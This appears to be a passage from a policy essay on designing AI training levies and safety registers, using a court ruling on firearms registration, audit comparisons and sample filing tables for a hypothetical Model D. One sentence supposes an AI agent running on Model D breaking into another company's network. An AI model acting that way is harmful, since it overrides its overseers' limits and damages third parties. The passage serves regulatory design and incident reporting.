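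Judge James Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed on 5 August 2026 in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. Congress can act only under powers listed in the Constitution, and he found that it had passed the firearms law under its power to tax. A tax must raise at least some money. Since registration existed to help collect the tax, it had no purpose under the taxing power once the rate was zero.

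The government replied that the register still helped it collect the annual tax of $500 or $1,000 on gun businesses. Hendrix rejected this because that tax had its own registration rule. He also refused to uphold the register under Congress's power over interstate commerce, because Congress had never invoked that power in the Act.

His last point is debatable. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court said that a law's validity doesn't depend on which power Congress claims to be using, so a judge in another case could disagree with him. But no higher court will review his ruling, because the Justice Department decided not to appeal. In a letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, members of Congress had urged it not to.

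Hendrix's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) quotes a lawyer for Everytown, a gun-control group, who called the result "the antithesis of public safety". *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026), published on a site run by Everytown, reports that the government had a week to ask for a delay and missed the deadline.

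On 9 October, ATF stopped enforcing registration of the untaxed weapons for everyone. Its director, Rob Cekada, said a national policy was fairer than a patchwork of rules (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). Owners can still register voluntarily (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*). Machine guns are still taxed, so the duty to register them remains. For the other weapons, compulsory registration ended after 92 years, about nine months after the tax did.

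A federal training levy could have the same weakness. The developer of Model C could argue that its filing supported no revenue if the duty to file rested only on the power to tax and, as suggested earlier, no levy was due on an internal model until a product used it. Congress could reply that the levy on C might come due later, but it would be safer to base the register expressly on the commerce power and give it a safety purpose of its own.

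State legislatures and the British Parliament don't have to identify a listed power in this way. But any later government can cut a levy or stop enforcing it, so legislators everywhere should keep the register and its funding in provisions that would survive the levy's repeal.

### Late returns and early warnings

Suppose Model D's developer starts pre-training on 1 March 2027 and finishes on 18 July. It spends the next two months on reinforcement learning and releases the model on 1 November. If the law copied the MLC's timetable for annual returns, the return would be due on 30 June 2028, 16 months after training began and eight months after release.

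Suppose that on 10 December 2027 an AI agent running on Model D breaks into another company's network, and the developer recognises that day that New York law covers the incident. The developer would have to tell the state by 13 December, more than six months before the annual return was due. Monthly returns would first reveal the training run on 15 May 2027, when it was already more than half finished.

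A tax filing can be required before the taxed event. Under the firearms law, a buyer had to apply and wait for approval, sometimes for weeks, before taking the weapon. A levy law could require a brief notice 30 days before a large training run, without requiring approval, and the final figures and payment later.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that early notice gives testers and security agencies time to prepare and lets the regulator check whether the planned dates, compute, data and expected capabilities are roughly in proportion. If a developer planned to use ten times the compute of its last model but predicted no improvement, the regulator would want to know why. Belfield expects the burden to be small, since a company has to work out most of this to plan the run.

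Forecasts fit badly into a royalty return because the law punishes false returns and forecasts are often wrong. Model D's developer might honestly forecast 10²⁶ FLOP and then use 1.11 × 10²⁶. The law should label estimates as such, require an update when one changes by, say, 20%, and penalise a developer only for figures it didn't believe.

Incident reports should go straight to the regulator. If each report includes the number of the training run, an official could still use the register to look up the model's compute and parent models within minutes.

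### Royalty auditors and safety auditors

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that already pays for a royalty audit might ask why it needs another. The two audits overlap when they check training compute and trace data, but they are otherwise very different:

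| | Royalty audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer pay what it owed? | Does the developer control the dangers of its models? |
| Standard | Licence terms and rates | Safety law and the developer's own safety framework |
| Staff | Accountants, with engineers for the compute figure | Machine-learning engineers, security testers and specialists in hazards such as biology |
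| Evidence | Ledger, contracts, job logs and data records | Model tests, attempts to defeat safeguards, access controls and incident records |
| Example of a serious finding | A payment 10% too low | One safeguard that anyone can switch off |
| Who should hear first | The developer, which can correct a draft | The regulator, if the danger is urgent |

An accountant could confirm every figure in Model D's return without discovering that half the company's staff could copy the model's weights. It would still make sense for one team of engineers to check the chip-hours and give both auditors the result. Each auditor would then write a separate report, because the royalty report may go to people who shouldn't see the safety findings.

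One body could do engineering work for both the levy and safety oversight more easily than it could be loyal to both creators and the public. Under the Southampton proposal by Javanshir and colleagues, the trustees would owe their duties to creators, who could elect them. If the trustees learned from a developer's answer to a safety question that it had used pirated novels, they might feel bound to act for the novelists. They would have no equivalent duty to the public if they learned of a backdoor, and creators could object if they spent levy money looking for one.

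The separate audit utility would avoid much of this conflict, but it would publish its findings. That is appropriate for royalty disputes and dangerous when a report describes how to steal a model, so the utility would need the power to keep safety findings confidential.

Some rightsholders also compete with the developers. Thomson Reuters, for example, owns Westlaw and sells AI tools to lawyers. Belfield argues that giving sensitive plans to governments shouldn't raise competition-law concerns, but that sharing them privately among selected competitors might. A society whose board included such rightsholders would therefore be a poor choice to receive release dates or expected capabilities.

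### The risk of another copy

Model D's safety file would help a thief steal the model's weights. The training dates show when the finished weights will exist, the address shows where, and the security section shows which defences to expect. Each item may be fairly harmless alone, but together they could save an attacker months of work.

Each extra copy increases the chance of a leak. If each organisation that holds the file has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 18% with one holder and 33% with two. A small collecting society may well have weaker security than a government department, although governments lose data too. In 2015 the US personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

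Some fields are less sensitive than others. Belfield points out that outsiders can often identify the largest data centres from satellite images and power connections, so hiding an address may achieve little. He suggests that companies could state publicly that their security meets their commitments, and give the details only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry collect only the information it needs. A regulator or society can keep a register without storing the model's weights, and an auditor who has to examine them can do so at the company.

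### Three ways to connect the levy and the register

The simplest arrangement is for the collecting society to forward its returns to the regulator. The developer files once and the government needs little new software. But the society sees every answer, including those it doesn't need, and the regulator has to wait for the society to send them. Forwarding would be acceptable for a bare list of training runs, which the regulator could check against its own records, but it is a bad way to handle security plans or test results.

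A split filing sends each part of a single form to the body that needs it. Similarly, American pension plans file one annual form that serves the Labor Department, the tax authority and the federal pension insurer. An AI developer would upload its form to a government website, which would send book titles to the society, cluster details to the regulator and the compute figure to both. This avoids most duplicate work and prevents the developer from giving each body a different compute figure. The main weakness is that anyone who broke into the website could get the whole form, unless the website deleted each part after delivery.

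With two separate systems, the developer would file a safety notice with the regulator and a levy return with the society, each on its own timetable. The systems would share only an identifier for the developer, model and run. The regulator would issue the identifier when it received the first notice, and the society would reject any return without it. Financial regulators adopted a similar identifier for companies after the 2008 crisis, when they had struggled to work out who was exposed to Lehman Brothers.

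| | Society forwards returns | One filing, split | Separate systems with a shared identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the society sees | Everything | Royalty fields and compute | Royalty fields and compute |
| When the regulator hears | After the society | When the developer files | Before training |
| Effect of ending the levy | Reports stop | Safety part continues if it has its own legal basis | Safety notices continue |
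| Work for the developer | One form | One form | Two forms with a few repeated fields |
| Main weakness | Conflicting loyalties | One valuable target for hackers | Figures that may disagree |

Separate systems are the best choice for frontier models because the regulator gets its notice early, the society never receives the sensitive fields, and the register doesn't depend on the levy. Disagreements between the two filings can also be useful, so the society could send the regulator its list of run numbers and declared compute each quarter. This would need a short exception to the society's confidentiality rules. If the society had 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run and the regulator had 7.2 × 10²⁵, an official would ask the developer to explain the difference. The regulator wouldn't send its own list back, since the existence of an internal model may be secret.

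This comparison would catch clerical errors and developers that tell the two bodies different things, but not training runs that a developer had hidden from both.

A small country might reasonably prefer a split filing because it is cheaper than running two systems. It should still set separate deadlines for the early notice and incident reports, and let the regulator receive them without waiting for the royalty section.

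### A sample filing for Model D

Suppose the regulator gives the developer the number 014. Run 014-D-1 is the abandoned first attempt at Model D, 014-D-2 is the final pre-training run, and 014-D-3 is the reinforcement learning run. The developer's own Model T is the teacher that generated D's synthetic data. The law charges $200,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP for final pre-training and reinforcement learning. The developer files under two separate systems.

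These fields could reasonably form part of a levy return, although some would go only to the regulator:

| Field | Entry | Recipient | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 014, legal name and contact | Both | Company register |
| Model and runs | 014-D-1, 014-D-2, 014-D-3 | Both | Regulator's notices; job logs |
| Planned pre-training dates | 1 March to 18 July 2027 | Regulator, 30 days before the run | Chip reservations |
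| Planned compute | 10²⁶ FLOP (estimate) | Regulator, 30 days before the run | Planned model size, data and chip-hours |
| Chargeable compute | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training; 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning | Both, after training | Job logs, cloud bills and, for pre-training, the two compute formulas |
| Other compute | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the abandoned run; 1.6 × 10²⁵ for recomputation; 1.0 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data | Regulator | Job logs |
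| Cluster | Address, owner and 20,000 chips | Regulator | Purchase records, electricity bills and a site visit |
| Data by category | Web 30 trillion tokens; synthetic 5; code 3; books 1; news 0.6; journals 0.4 | Both | Fingerprints and inspection of the data pipeline |
| Works and direct licences | Titles, owners and licence numbers | Society | Contracts and purchase records |
| Hazard filtering | Subjects screened and amount removed | Regulator | Filter tests with planted documents |
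| Parents and teachers | Model T, through 5 trillion synthetic tokens | Regulator | Generation logs and dataset records |
| Levy due | $22.2 million | Society | Calculation from chargeable compute |

An auditor can check a training run's compute in several ways, but may have to rely on the developer's logs to link the run to Model T. The regulator should record which fields have been verified, so that an official reading the file in 2030 doesn't mistake the developer's unverified claims for verified facts.

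Other information belongs outside any levy return, because it has nothing to do with the payment and changes on a different timetable:

| Information | What the regulator should receive | When | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected capability and risk | Developer's forecast, including any danger threshold it may reach | Before training | Results from earlier models; later tests |
| Capability tests | Methods, scores and failures | Before release or heavy internal use | Independent testers with access to the model |
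| Safeguards | How the developer blocks dangerous requests | Before release, and after major changes | Attempts to defeat them |
| Protection of the weights | Who can reach them and how the company detects theft | Before training, with later updates | Security inspection |
| Internal use | Tasks, permissions and number of agents | Before heavy use, then every three months | Usage logs and staff interviews |
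| Incidents | What happened and which run produced the model | Within 72 hours, or sooner if life is at risk | System logs and follow-up investigation |

If the developer trains Model D further in 2028, it gives notice of run 014-D-4 and names 014-D-3 as the parent. The society needs a new return only for the added compute and data. The regulator needs new test results as well, even if the extra training costs almost nothing, because the earlier results are from before that training.
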